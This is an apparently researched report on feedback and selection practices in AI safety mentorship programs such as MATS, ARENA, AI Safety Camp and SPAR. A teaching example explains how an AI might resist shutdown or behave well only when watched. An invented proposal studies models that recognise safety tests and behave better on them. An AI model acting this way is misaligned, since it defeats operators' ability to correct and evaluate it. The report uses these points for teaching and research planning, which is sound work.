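# Feedback Practices in AI Safety Mentorship and Training Programs

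## The programs and who gives feedback in them

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers never intended. Many newcomers enter the field through programs that place them with someone more experienced for a few weeks or months. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory of such programs, calls mentored research programs the most common route into research roles for people from outside the field. Some programs teach set exercises, and others have newcomers carry out a research project. In all of them, much of what newcomers get is feedback from someone who reads their question, plan, code or draft and points out what is wrong with it.

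The programs use different words for the people they train. MATS long called them "scholars" and now calls them "fellows", while SPAR calls them "mentees". In this report, a participant is anyone in training, and a mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises a participant's project. Most of what outsiders know about the programs comes from the programs themselves, especially from retrospectives, which are reports that a program publishes on one of its rounds, usually based on surveys of participants and mentors.

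### Four programs

MATS began as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Its participants do research full-time under a mentor, most of them in Berkeley and some in London. The autumn 2026 round lasted ten weeks and ended on December 4. MATS has announced that the next round starts on January 19, 2027, lasts twelve weeks and pays $6,400 a month. Each participant joins a stream, which consists of one mentor or mentoring team and their participants. The streams in MATS's *Autumn 2026* cover subjects ranging from deceptive AI models to protective equipment against engineered pathogens, and participants who show promise can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. The summer round was the largest to date, with 120 participants and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied for it and about 120 received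 offers, according to a selection analysis from MATS (2026). MATS requires no prior experience in AI safety, but Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 28% of that round's participants held a PhD or were working towards one.

AI Safety Camp runs online for three months, and participants work in teams instead of individual placements. Each team's project lead (called a "research lead" in earlier editions) proposes the project, picks the members and runs the work. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026, and its listed projects included a study of tools that monitor a model's internal activity and a YouTube channel about losing control of AI. In a funding appeal, AI Safety Camp put its scale at more than 150 people and 40 projects. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen describes growing interest from early-career professionals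 who want to test whether the field suits them. Ellen says they have backgrounds such as law or hardware design and often live far from the field's hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Acceptance rates vary by project because each lead chooses separately. Larkin repeats an estimate of about 20% for part-time remote programs as a group.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught course in London where participants mostly work on problems that have already been solved. Its eighth round ran for five weeks, from May 25 to June 26, 2026. It began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and ways of testing language models. Participants spent the last week on their own projects. ARENA received 571 applications. Its report gives the number of successful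 applicants as 30 in one place and 35 in another, or about 5% or 6% of applicants; 27 people started and 26 finished. Of those 26, twelve held or were pursuing doctorates and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, so many of them were not beginners. A ninth round ran in October and November.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches participants with mentors for three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. The previous round had 80 projects and 309 participants, according to Kairos, the organisation that runs the program. Participants include undergraduates and mid-career professionals, and many have never done research. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects found a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and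 ten. One project received 249 applications, while another received five. Mentors who propose a project must supply a clear theory of change, which sets out the steps by which the project would reduce risk from AI.

### Who comments on a participant's work

The mentor has the most say over a participant's future but may see only an hour of their work a week. The people who see most of the participant's daily work usually have the least say.

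MATS tells participants to expect at least that hour, with messages in between. Streams differ a good deal. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two or three hours are not unusual, while one biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and warns applicants, "I will not debug code." A mentor on such a schedule mostly sees what the participant chooses to bring. Mentors still have a lot of power. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions at key milestones and is the default person to ask for feedback. MATS mentors formally evaluate their participants. SPAR says that many of its mentors invite participants back for further projects or hire them. Mentors who have no job to offer can still write references, and MATS found that references from AI safety organisations carried more weight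 in its selection than any other kind.

Project leads in AI Safety Camp do much of a mentor's job with fewer credentials. The camp asks them for a project idea and "some research experience". They choose who joins the team, and they see and steer the work from inside it. They also receive feedback from the organisers, who help them turn the idea into a plan before the team exists.

In addition to mentors, MATS employs research managers, who meet participants regularly, usually weekly, to discuss progress, obstacles and plans. Participants may tell them about a stalled week or a quarrel that they never mention to the mentor. The mentor and the participant still make the decisions about the research. But the managers also meet most mentors weekly, so participants have some reason to wonder whether their mentor will hear what they tell the manager.

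In a taught course, teaching assistants work most closely with participants, answering questions and helping with exercises. They see participants' code when they get stuck on it, a closer view than most mentors ever get. They have little formal power over participants' careers, because ARENA measures progress mainly by participants' ratings of their own skills before and after the course. Their opinions can still matter informally. For example, one of the 2026 assistants, Callum McDougall, works at Google DeepMind.

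Organisers see plans and paperwork. At AI Safety Camp, they decide which projects may recruit a team, and they have told prospective leads that they will reject a project they expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety. This gives them direct power over leads, and power over team members only through the leads. SPAR's organisers require regular written reports from participants but let mentors choose the participants. In MATS's winter 2023–24 round, the executive team decided how many places each mentor got.

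Midway through MATS, participants traditionally submit a research plan that states the risk they want to address, how their project would reduce it, and what they will do. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded these plans, and the audience rated the final talks. Such graders judge a document or a 15-minute talk but see little of the months of work around it, and their only influence is the score they give.

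Peers see nearly all of each other's work. ARENA participants work through exercises in pairs, so each sees the other's mistakes. At the end of each day, participants fill in a two-minute form, and their answers about the pairing go into an algorithm designed to match people who work well together. A peer's poor opinion can therefore change future pairings but has no other formal effect. In MATS, some teams in the Anthropic stream meet daily without their mentors, so colleagues can see problems several days before a mentor could hear of them.

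### What the feedback is for

Object-level feedback is meant to improve the work. It addresses whether an idea or result is right, rather than how the person works or thinks. Suppose a participant's draft paper claims that a new method catches deceptive answers but never compares it with a simpler method. The mentor points this out, and the participant improves the paper by running the comparison.

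The same mentor could use the same draft to train the participant's judgment, by asking what else might explain the result without mentioning the missing comparison. This takes longer and may not improve the paper this week, but a participant who finds the gap unaided may look for it next time. Rocket and colleagues list "taste" among the qualities MATS wants to develop, meaning good judgment about matters such as which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test and when to abandon a line of research.

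Programs also use feedback to decide who advances. Before the winter 2023–24 round, Neel Nanda, a returning MATS mentor, took 30 people into a month-long remote training phase that ended in a research sprint. Nanda used the sprint to help decide who would continue to the main program, and ten people did.

These purposes conflict. The conflict between the first two is the easiest to miss, because everyone involved is pleased with the result. SPAR recruits mentors partly by offering them help with their own research agendas, and a mentor who wants a finished paper will usually find it quicker to point out a flaw than to wait for the participant to see it. If the participant accepts the correction but can't reconstruct the reasons for it, they are deferring to the mentor, and the paper improves without any improvement in their judgment.

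Judging people does more damage, because it affects what they show. A participant whose experiment has been failing for two weeks would do well to show it to the mentor, who may spot the error in minutes. But if the mentor will soon write an evaluation or a reference, the participant also has a reason to wait, tidy up the account and present the one run that worked. Participants avoid asking basic questions for the same reason. The mentor then gives worse advice because the project looks healthier than it is.

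The strength of this incentive to look good should depend on the odds and the stakes. Two thirds of the people in Nanda's training phase did not go on, so participants had a strong reason to look good. The MATS extension is easier to get, since about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received it, though people who expected a refusal may not have applied. The odds of getting a job offer or a strong reference are not known, but these probably matter more to many participants. ARENA participants have less reason to hide their difficulties, apart from embarrassment, because no later stage of the course depends on a teaching assistant's approval.

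Programs have a good reason to let the people who give feedback also judge participants. Someone has to decide who gets the next six months of funding, and a mentor who has watched a participant discover a mistake and recover from it knows something that a stranger could not learn from an application form. MATS found that what it can learn from applications only weakly predicts mentors' later evaluations, so even with better admissions, someone would still need to judge participants during the program.

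### Why mentor time is scarce

More frequent meetings would let mentors see the failures as well as the successes, but would take time from the mentors' own research. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors in the winter 2023–24 round what they would give up to take on one more participant, and 95% said progress on their own projects. The round had at most 23 mentors, so all but one of those who answered said this. The question was hypothetical, and the figure shows that mentors expected to lose time but not how much, since a mentor who would lose an hour a week counts the same as one who would lose a day. Most of these projects were also safety research. Rocket and colleagues cite the loss to justify a high bar for admission, and say they would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

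MATS was short of money that winter and admitted fewer people than its mentors would have liked, so at least some of them thought an extra participant was worth the lost research. The programs have enough volunteers to mentor, but they are short of time from people whose judgment they trust. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that summer in a round that had 57 mentors. When MATS chose mentors for the winter 2023–24 round, it asked trusted experts about them and weighed their research and mentoring experience, and the people who do well on those counts tend to be busy.

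Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, MATS went from 1.7 participants per mentor to 1.2. Several mentors may share one project, so this ratio is a poor measure of how many hours of mentoring each participant gets. A twelve-week program at 40 hours a week comes to 480 hours of work, and the minimum of one hour a week with a mentor covers only 12 of them, or 2.5%. SPAR mentors commit between 2 and 10 hours a week, and in autumn 2025 a project had about four participants on average. A mentor who committed 2 hours and met four participants separately would have half an hour a week for each and no time to read their drafts.

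The programs stretch a limited supply of senior mentors in different ways. MATS adds research managers and has used alumni as graders. ARENA writes its exercises once and reuses them, so a handful of teaching assistants can serve a whole class. SPAR accepts mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS participant, and AI Safety Camp goes further by letting the person with the idea lead the team. Except at ARENA, the extra feedback tends to come from people who know the field or the project less well than a senior mentor would.

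## Answering beginner questions in taught courses

Newcomers often can't tell whether a question is basic. A participant who doesn't see why their code fails, or why researchers worry about a particular risk, may have missed something that takes two minutes to explain or found a problem that nobody has solved. They have to weigh the risk of looking ignorant against the chance of losing a day by not asking. ARENA and similar courses deal with this partly by including answers to predictable questions in the exercises.

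### What a good answer does

Suppose a newcomer asks why people can't simply switch off an AI that misbehaves.

When a newcomer asks why an off switch wouldn't work, a dismissive reply would be that the field settled this years ago and that they should read more before posting. The newcomer learns nothing about AI from this, only that the question was embarrassing. They will probably ask fewer questions, including better ones. They may also keep believing that an off switch would work but stop saying so.

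Someone might answer a beginner's question with only a link to a long article about shutting down AI systems. That takes ten seconds, and it works if the beginner reads the article and finds the passage they need. But they may not know which argument is relevant to their question, and the person who sent the link never finds out what the beginner misunderstood.

A better reply starts by asking what the newcomer thinks would happen if somebody tried to turn the system off. Many people assume that a machine wouldn't resist because it has no fear of death, but resistance doesn't require fear. A system told to keep a website running, for example, has to stay on to do its task. Other newcomers assume that the operators would notice misbehaviour in time, and they need to hear that a system might behave well whenever people are watching. Others picture a single machine and haven't considered that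 copies could be running elsewhere.

The person answering should also concede that operators can cut the power to their own servers. The worry is that operators won't know they need to, or that the system will already have acted to prevent it. To check whether the newcomer has understood, the person answering can then ask about a system whose task is to run until midnight and then shut down. That system has a reason to stay on until midnight but not afterwards. A newcomer who works this out has learned an argument they can apply to other cases, whereas they might have learned only a conclusion from the link.

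This kind of answer takes a knowledgeable person perhaps ten minutes. None of the courses described below has compared these ways of answering, so the case for asking first rests on judgment.

### A day at ARENA

ARENA told applicants for its ninth round that, before the course, participants would get about eight hours of reading and exercises on the programming tools and mathematics they would need. Participants should therefore discover some of their most basic gaps in knowledge before they arrive.

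A course day runs from about ten to six and opens with a lecture. Participants then work in pairs through a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code they can run. In a typical exercise, they write a missing piece of code and run a test on it. If the test fails, they know at once that something is wrong, without asking anyone, and they can turn to a hint or the written solution. The notebooks often contain more than a day's work, and ARENA advises participants who are short of time to skip exercises or look at the answers.

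In *How ARENA course material gets made*, a longtime exercise writer says that anything that held them up while preparing the material is likely to become a hint. The writer first reproduces a published paper's results, taking notes on everything confusing, and then turns the work into exercises that each test one idea. One set of exercises, for example, has participants copy a pattern of activity from one run of a language model and insert it into another. They first do this in two steps, then learn to combine them, and the notebook includes a diagram the writer drew to clear up their own confusion about the difference. The writer also wants each section to end in a visible result, such as a graph or a model's output, because that is more satisfying than passing a test.

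Hints written this way cover the places where an experienced programmer got stuck. Someone who knows less will get stuck in other places too, and the easiest person to ask is their pair-programming partner. In the spring 2025 round, one participant told ARENA that partners were "always super helpful" in covering gaps in their knowledge of the programming tools. By summer 2026, pair programming divided opinion more than anything else in the course, although most participants liked it and many called it the most valuable format.

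When neither partner can find the problem, they can call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack, the course's messaging system. Unlike a hint, an assistant can ask what the pair think their code is doing. One participant in the sixth round said that the assistants sometimes just listened while the participant talked the problem through, and that this helped. Participants in the eighth round praised the assistants for admitting the limits of their understanding. Such admissions probably make it easier for beginners to ask questions, because they show that not knowing is normal.

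Automatic tests are less useful once participants reach questions of judgment. A program can check whether code runs, but a person usually has to judge whether a test of a model measures anything worth knowing. In the eighth round's week on testing language models, participants complained that the exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track. Some wanted more guidance on what makes a test of a model strong or weak, including what to compare the results with and when a difference is statistically significant.

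In the final week, participants choose a research paper related to the course and try to reproduce its results, or extend them if there is time. Teaching assistants still supervise, but participants have no notebook with solutions. If their results don't match the paper's, they have to work out whether they made a mistake, misread the method or found an error in the paper, which is closer to what a mentor will expect of them later.

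*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that new researchers mostly lack hands-on research skills rather than the knowledge in the course's notebooks, and proposes replacing most of the exercises with four one-week research projects. The complaint about the testing week gives this some support, because research raises many questions that no automatic test can settle. But someone would have to answer those questions throughout the four weeks of projects.

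### What three rounds of surveys show

Participants rate their own skills out of ten in surveys before the first day and on the last day. The figures below come from ARENA's reports on its sixth, seventh and eighth rounds.

| | Sixth round (Sept–Oct 2025) | Seventh round (Jan–Feb 2026) | Eighth round (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Rating of teaching | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
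| Inner workings of models, before and after | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Testing language models, before and after | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Found the course too short | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Estimated weeks to learn it alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain because the reports are inconsistent. Another passage in the sixth-round report gives starting scores of 3.4 and 3.9, while the table gives 3.7 and 4.2. The lower pair matches the fifth round's figures, so somebody probably copied the old text without updating it. The eighth-round report gives both 6.3 and 6.4 as the final score on the inner workings of models.

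Participants in every round thought they had improved by about three points in each subject. The gains were larger when ARENA asked about a specific task. In the eighth round, confidence in building one standard kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, while confidence in reinforcement learning as a whole rose from 3.0 to 6.0. People who have just built an agent have good reason to say they can, but the course may also have shown them how much they still don't know about the rest of reinforcement learning.

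That second effect makes the starting scores hard to trust, as some participants pointed out in the sixth round. ARENA responded by adding a question about how accurate the first self-rating had been. Answers in the seventh round split about evenly between too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most people thought their first rating had been about right, a sizeable minority thought it had been too low, and two thought it had been too high.

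None of these rounds has a separate rating for teaching assistants. ARENA took the seventh round's 8.9 for teaching as a sign that participants were pleased with the assistants, but the assistants also gave lectures, and participants may have been rating those. The best evidence about the assistants is therefore the comments, which are numerous and positive, though ARENA chose which ones to publish.

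ARENA's teaching score fell from 9.3 in the fifth round to 8.7 in the sixth, with largely the same staff. ARENA suspected that participants preferred different styles of teaching, with some wanting no lectures. In a group of 27, four people giving a 5 instead of a 9 would account for nearly the whole drop, so it is weak evidence that the teaching got worse.

ARENA's participants have repeatedly complained about the pace of the course. Some in the sixth round wanted two weeks on the inner workings of models instead of one. ARENA kept the course at five weeks and ran the seventh round with essentially the same structure. For the eighth, it added a large amount of new material, including topics it had started developing after requests from participants and others, and put some of it into the week on the inner workings of models. Participants found that week more intense than the rest of the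 course, and some reported getting through only about half of it. The extra material may have caused this, but this group also had fewer software engineers than the previous one and rated its starting knowledge of neural networks lower.

About ten of the 26 participants in the eighth round criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, while a similar number praised them. ARENA plans to respond with more help, and is considering bookable one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants and group drop-in sessions on the afternoons of the hardest days. It told applicants that the ninth round would keep broadly the same structure. Over three rounds, complaints and requests led to new exercises and an extra survey question, but hardly changed how participants get help.

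Organisers choose the format mostly by judgment. ARENA explained in its report on the second round that it emphasised exercises so that participants would know how to use their skills instead of just reading about them. That reason is sensible, but nobody has compared the course with and without pairs, or with more and fewer assistants.

### The same exercises with less help

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from other courses that use ARENA's exercises with fewer staff. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught part of the material on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, with one remote teaching assistant. According to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, 19 of 21 participants finished, and on average they put their chance of completing the material alone at 41.8%. This suggests that a fixed weekly session and a few peers can keep people going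 without many experts present. But participants also paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, refundable only if they finished, and the estimate comes from people who had just completed the course with others.

TARA changed the pairs every week and expected the mix of experience to help people learn, but some participants felt that the skill gap held them back. A stronger partner can answer a beginner's question, but can also finish the exercise before the beginner has worked out what to ask. One of the 19 participants came away less motivated to work in AI safety, mainly because the material was difficult. ARENA's matching algorithm may avoid some bad pairs, but a beginner may report working well with a partner who does everything for them.

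*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, by Vili and Dmitrii, describes a Finnish course whose 12 participants had even less help. They studied ARENA's material online for five weeks, then met for a week of projects. Vili, the only teacher, was online for three or four hours a day, while participants lived anywhere from East Asia to the US west coast. The organisers encouraged pair programming, but it happened only a few times because participants lived in different time zones, worked at different speeds and hardly knew each other.

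Much of the help came from language models instead. Models have improved a lot since that summer, and a beginner can ask one a question at any hour without embarrassment. They may well take over most routine questions about code. But a model asked for working code will usually supply it, and a participant who pastes it in will pass the test without learning what was wrong. Vili also found that several very stressed participants relaxed after a short chat. Sometimes Vili also cut their workload, which they might never have thought to request.

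### Discussion groups

Courses that teach arguments instead of code can't check answers automatically, so most of them rely on discussion. In winter 2023–24, MATS replaced its preparatory reading course with discussions of AI safety strategy that ran alongside participants' research. Rocket and colleagues attributed the change to lack of time and participants' feedback. After that round, MATS planned to change the format of the discussions too.

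Discussions are hard to pitch at the right level when participants know different amounts. MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate would know as much as someone who had finished an introductory course, but it encouraged others to apply too. Pairs in an exercise class can work at their own speed, while someone in a discussion who already knows why an off switch might fail has to sit through the explanation.

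The organisers of an early online reading course tried to avoid this by grouping people with similar backgrounds. In the summer of 2021, they placed 168 participants in groups of about five, matched by knowledge of AI safety, technical skill and career stage. Each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half a week over seven weeks. Of the 83 people who answered the final survey, about 83% felt comfortable contributing. Among those who didn't, the reasons included knowing less than the others and feeling too junior. More participants probably felt uncomfortable than the survey recorded, because about half never answered it and a few groups had shrunk to almost nothing.

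The facilitators also thought it was important to match people by expertise. Not all of the facilitators were experts, and the organisers classed 11 of the 28 as having the technical background of a computer science undergraduate. The organisers offered them a guide with prompts for each week and a one-hour workshop that included practice in handling a difficult discussion. Today BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, promises that an expert will lead every discussion.

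Vili and Dmitrii had no time to lead the discussions on their Finnish course, so they gave three groups detailed instructions for running their own. Participants loved the readings, but their opinions of the discussions ranged from great to mild. The organisers now advise others to use a facilitator, or at least to appoint one from within the group. The course had only 12 people, so this is weak evidence that participants want someone to lead. None of these courses tested whether participants learn more when someone does. A group without a leader can easily spend an hour swapping conclusions, because nobody has the job of asking which premise a disagreement depends on.

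### Questions from outside any program

Most people with a beginner's question are not on a course. ARENA runs a Slack group for people studying its material on their own. On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's public discussion, people have opened threads for any question about AI safety, however basic. These threads make asking less embarrassing, and a good answer stays online for the next person. Several people may also answer the same question, so a newcomer who gets only a link from one may get an explanation from another. But threads have no enrolment or final survey, so nobody knows how many readers leave with a better understanding.

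A clinical psychologist who interviewed 14 newcomers a few years ago found that many had trouble before they could form a clear question. Most had become interested in AI safety between six and 18 months earlier. Almost all, especially those from unusual backgrounds such as psychology, found the field hard to navigate because it had many topics and people to follow and little of it was organized for beginners. Almost half had nobody around them who shared their interest. The psychologist recruited them through an AI alignment Slack group and told them the interviews were about their problems, so newcomers who were doing well had less reason to reply.

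Several of the newcomers said that people in the field were generally willing to help, so unfriendliness was probably not the main obstacle. One wanted to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but couldn't tell how to do anything useful. This newcomer thought the only people qualified to advise worked at a handful of organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone in this position might learn what interpretability is from a question thread, but would need advice on what to try next from a person who knew both the research and the newcomer's skills.

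## Reviewing project proposals before the work begins

Anyone who applies to lead a project at AI Safety Camp gets advice on what to try next from someone who has read their plan and discussed it with them. Criticism is easy to act on at this stage. If an organiser finds a flaw in a plan in October, the applicant rewrites a page, but by March the same flaw might set a whole team back several weeks.

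### From first draft to decision

In its call for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp asked for drafts by September 28, 2025, and said it didn't expect a fully formed research plan. The idea didn't have to be original, as long as applicants understood why they wanted to work on it and cited whoever they took it from. Leads of research projects needed some experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier program like MATS.

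The organiser whose ideas best matched a proposal worked on it with the applicant, mainly by commenting on the document. The camp promised at least one call to everyone who met the deadline. It also planned to ask former project leads and up to a handful of other trusted people for more comments.

Applicants then had until October 19 to revise, and the organisers judged only the revised version. They asked whether the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, whether it might cause harm, and whether the lead had the skill, commitment and time to see it through. AI Safety Camp posted the accepted proposals on November 1, a week later than planned, on its *11th edition* page, which lists 27 projects. Leads had until December 21 to choose their teams.

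AI Safety Camp's twelfth edition is now under way. Larkin lists team applications as running from November 13 to 29, 2026, so the organisers should have finished reviewing the leads' proposals. In March, the camp said it intended to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during the application process, which suggests that weak assumptions had been getting through.

### What the template exposes

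Applicants write their proposals in AI Safety Camp's template, which lists questions for anyone unsure what to cover. The first question is about the project's theory of change, and applicants struggle to answer it when they have found an interesting subject but can't name anyone who would act on the results.

The organisers also ask what has to be true about AI or society for the theory of change to work. For example, one project in the eleventh edition designs markets for permits to train large AI models, which matters much more if governments are willing to limit such training. A lead who had never considered that would have trouble answering the question.

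Asking for the first step reveals plans that are only goals. "Review the literature" is a bad sign because anyone can write it without having thought about the project. Asking for a backup plan reveals projects in which one failed experiment would leave the team with nothing to report.

Applicants also describe the most and least ambitious versions of their project. If even the least ambitious version would take a year, the project is too big for the camp. An applicant who can't describe a smaller version may not know which part of the project matters most.

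With the question about possible harm, the organisers want to know how the work could make the world worse, for instance by helping developers build more capable systems or by publishing dangerous information. The question is easy to misread as one about failure, but the organisers explain in the template that a project has no downside risk if the worst realistic outcome is that nothing gets done.

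### A vague proposal and its revision

Suppose an applicant submits this summary: "Language models may behave well only when they notice a test. We will study this problem and develop ways to prevent it." The subject is important, but a reviewer couldn't tell from this what the team would do or when the work would be finished. Here is an invented example of the comments and changes that might follow.

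| Question | Organiser's comment | Applicant's change |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Who would act on your results? | People who test models before release could rewrite the tests that models recognise. |
| Assumptions | A model might notice a test and behave the same anyway. | The team will measure behaviour as well as recognition. |
| First step | What will you do in the first week? | Show one model 50 safety tests and 50 ordinary requests, and ask which are tests. |
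| Backup plan | What if the model can't tell them apart? | Try a stronger model, and publish the result either way. |
| Most and least ambitious version | "Ways to prevent it" could take years. | At least, an answer for one model. At most, a guide to writing less recognisable tests, tried on several models. |
| Possible harm | Could a list of giveaways teach future models to spot tests? | Share the list privately with testers and publish only the totals. |

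The revised summary might read: "Safety tests mislead developers if models recognise them and behave better as a result. We will measure how accurately one model can tell 50 safety tests from 50 ordinary requests, and whether it behaves better on the tests it recognises. We will then remove the clues from those tests and see whether its behaviour changes."

An organiser might still object that the tests a model recognises could also be the ones where behaving well is easiest. Removing the clues addresses this objection because the task itself stays the same. The plan also fits the time available. Four people working ten hours a week from January 12 to April 19 have 560 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's full-time work.

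The camp has accepted looser plans than this. In the eleventh edition, the lead of a project on using consumer pressure against AI companies proposed to start with safety scorecards, but added that "the actual plan will be negotiated between project participants." That may be reasonable for unpaid volunteers, who are more likely to stay if they have helped choose the plan, but it means that an accepted project may not have been fully worked out.

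### What the review costs

In April 2024, when it had two staff, AI Safety Camp called individual feedback on every proposal "the biggest bottleneck in our system" and asked for volunteers to help. The number of proposals was growing. According to the camp's statistics, it admitted 14 of the 22 people who applied to lead a project in the eighth edition, 24 of 40 in the ninth and 31 of 51 in the tenth. The camp let people submit as many proposals as they liked for the 2025 edition, but set a limit of two a year later.

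AI Safety Camp reported that one organiser, Robert Kralisch, evaluated and commented on 31 proposals for its eleventh edition and accepted 19. A second organiser handled projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, which had doubled in number to ten.

The camp doesn't publish how long a review takes. If an organiser spends an hour and a half reading and commenting on the first draft, an hour on the call, another hour on further comments and half an hour on the decision, each proposal takes four hours, and 31 proposals take 124. All but the half hour for each decision falls in the three weeks between the two deadlines, or about 36 hours a week for one person. If every step took half as long, it would still be about 18 hours a week.

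In a discussion of its funding appeal for the same edition, AI Safety Camp said that its organisers spent more than half their time on communications and logistics. It estimated that two organisers could host 25 projects, and that adding a third to help evaluate technical proposals would raise this to 35.

The review still looks worthwhile. It took 124 hours for 19 accepted projects, or about six and a half hours per project, while a team of four will spend 560 hours on its project. A week of that team's time is 40 hours, so the review saves about as much time as it takes if it prevents one team in six from wasting a week. This estimate treats an organiser's hour as worth no more than a participant's, which makes the review look better, but it also leaves out whatever the rejected applicants learned.

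### How MATS chose from 2,200 applicants

MATS could not have done the same in 2026. Spending four hours on each of its roughly 2,200 summer applicants would have taken 8,800 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. MATS also had less need to, because its applicants were joining a mentor's stream and didn't have to bring a project for others to work on.

Before summer 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. That summer, MATS centralised the early stages and used language models for most of the reading. Applicants described their background, chose broad research areas and took a screening test that a language model graded. Language models then scored the materials of those who passed, using rubrics that listed criteria and the points for each. For applicants who wanted to do experimental work, MATS combined the scores for research, technical and soft skills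 into one. About 600 people advanced and applied to particular streams, which reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

The composite score agreed fairly well with the streams' choices. In random pairs of one applicant ranked by at least one stream and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this is partly circular, because low scores kept applicants from reaching the stage where streams ranked them. Among those who did reach it, the figure was 68%.

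Matching mentors' admission decisions is also easier than predicting who will do well. MATS found that a standard coding test predicted admission in three rounds but had almost no relation to mentors' later evaluations. In three earlier rounds, information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those evaluations. Mentors only evaluate people who got in, most of whom had strong applications, so these figures probably understate how well applications would predict performance across the whole pool. When MATS did this analysis in May, it had no mentor evaluations for the summer round, so it couldn't yet check whether the new process predicted performance.

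MATS also found that reviewers were implicitly marking down applications that looked machine-written, although it had no explicit policy against them. For the winter 2027 round, MATS announced in its *Frequently asked questions* that applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a form or test explicitly allows it, and that those who do may be disqualified.

### What rejected applicants are told

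AI Safety Camp gives project leads feedback before deciding on their proposals. A rejected lead has already had a call and comments on the proposal document, and can take the improved plan elsewhere. The camp didn't promise rejected leads a further explanation of its decision. People who apply to join a team depend on its lead for feedback. In the tenth edition, 418 people applied to join teams, and leads interviewed 258 and invited 173, so at least 85 of the applicants who weren't invited had an interview.

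MATS tells applicants when offers go out but doesn't promise feedback to those it rejects. It rejected about 2,080 people in summer 2026, and spending even ten minutes on feedback for each would have taken nearly 350 hours. MATS could send people their rubric scores with almost no extra work, but applicants would then learn to write for the rubric. Applications also predict performance only weakly, so a low score might discourage someone who would have done well.

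People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them clear the early stages. MATS can't yet tell whether they improved between applications or whether stronger applicants are more likely to reapply. If they did improve, even a sentence of feedback on what to work on could help them.

SPAR lets mentors select participants and decide what to ask applicants. *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, SPAR's page for prospective mentors, offers help with managing applications but doesn't ask mentors to explain rejections. A mentor with hundreds of applicants is unlikely to give explanations without being asked.

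### How SPAR vets its mentors' proposals

SPAR used to do very little vetting. In 2024, its *Information on being a mentor* stated that there was no application process for mentors. SPAR expected to host every proposal and to contact mentors privately if a project didn't meet its criteria, such as addressing catastrophic risk from AI.

By spring 2026, SPAR required mentors to apply. It wanted a clear theory of change, a project that part-time participants could finish within the round, and a team no larger than the mentor could comfortably supervise. Senior graduate students, academics and staff at AI labs could propose any project within SPAR's subject areas. Junior graduate students and people from MATS had to stay close to their existing research, and anyone else needed clear credentials for the project they proposed. On an earlier version of its website, SPAR also said that how rigorous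 a proposal had to be depended on the mentor's experience.

These rules rely heavily on the mentor's record. This saves a lot of work, since spending four hours reviewing each of more than 130 projects would take over 520 hours. It also makes some sense, because established researchers have had years of criticism from colleagues. But a good researcher can still propose a project that beginners can't do in three months. SPAR doesn't require mentoring experience, though it gives new mentors guidance.

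Applicants also provide a limited check, since mentors can drop a project if nobody suitable applies. This check is better at catching dull projects than unsound ones, because applicants who are new to research can't be expected to spot a bad assumption in a mentor's plan.

### Should the mentor or the participant set the project?

In AI Safety Camp's first five editions, participants chose their own topics and usually looked for a mentor only afterwards. An organiser later estimated that in most of those editions, at most a few teams had found a good match. In the sixth, mentors chose the topics and participants applied to work on them. The seventh was a small invitation-only event without a survey. Since the eighth, project leads have proposed the topics. The table shows average ratings from the camp's surveys.

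| Edition | Who set the topic | Forms returned | Mentors and feedback (out of 5) | Own productivity (out of 5) | Would recommend (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2020) | Participants | 19 | 3.72 | 3.33 | 8.44 |
| Fifth (2021) | Participants | 19 | 3.58 | 3.32 | 8.21 |
| Sixth (2022) | Mentors | 19 | 4.11 | 3.53 | 8.68 |
| Eighth (2023) | Project leads | 34 | No figure | 3.50 | 7.56 |
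| Ninth (2024) | Project leads | 44 | No figure | 3.48 | 8.30 |

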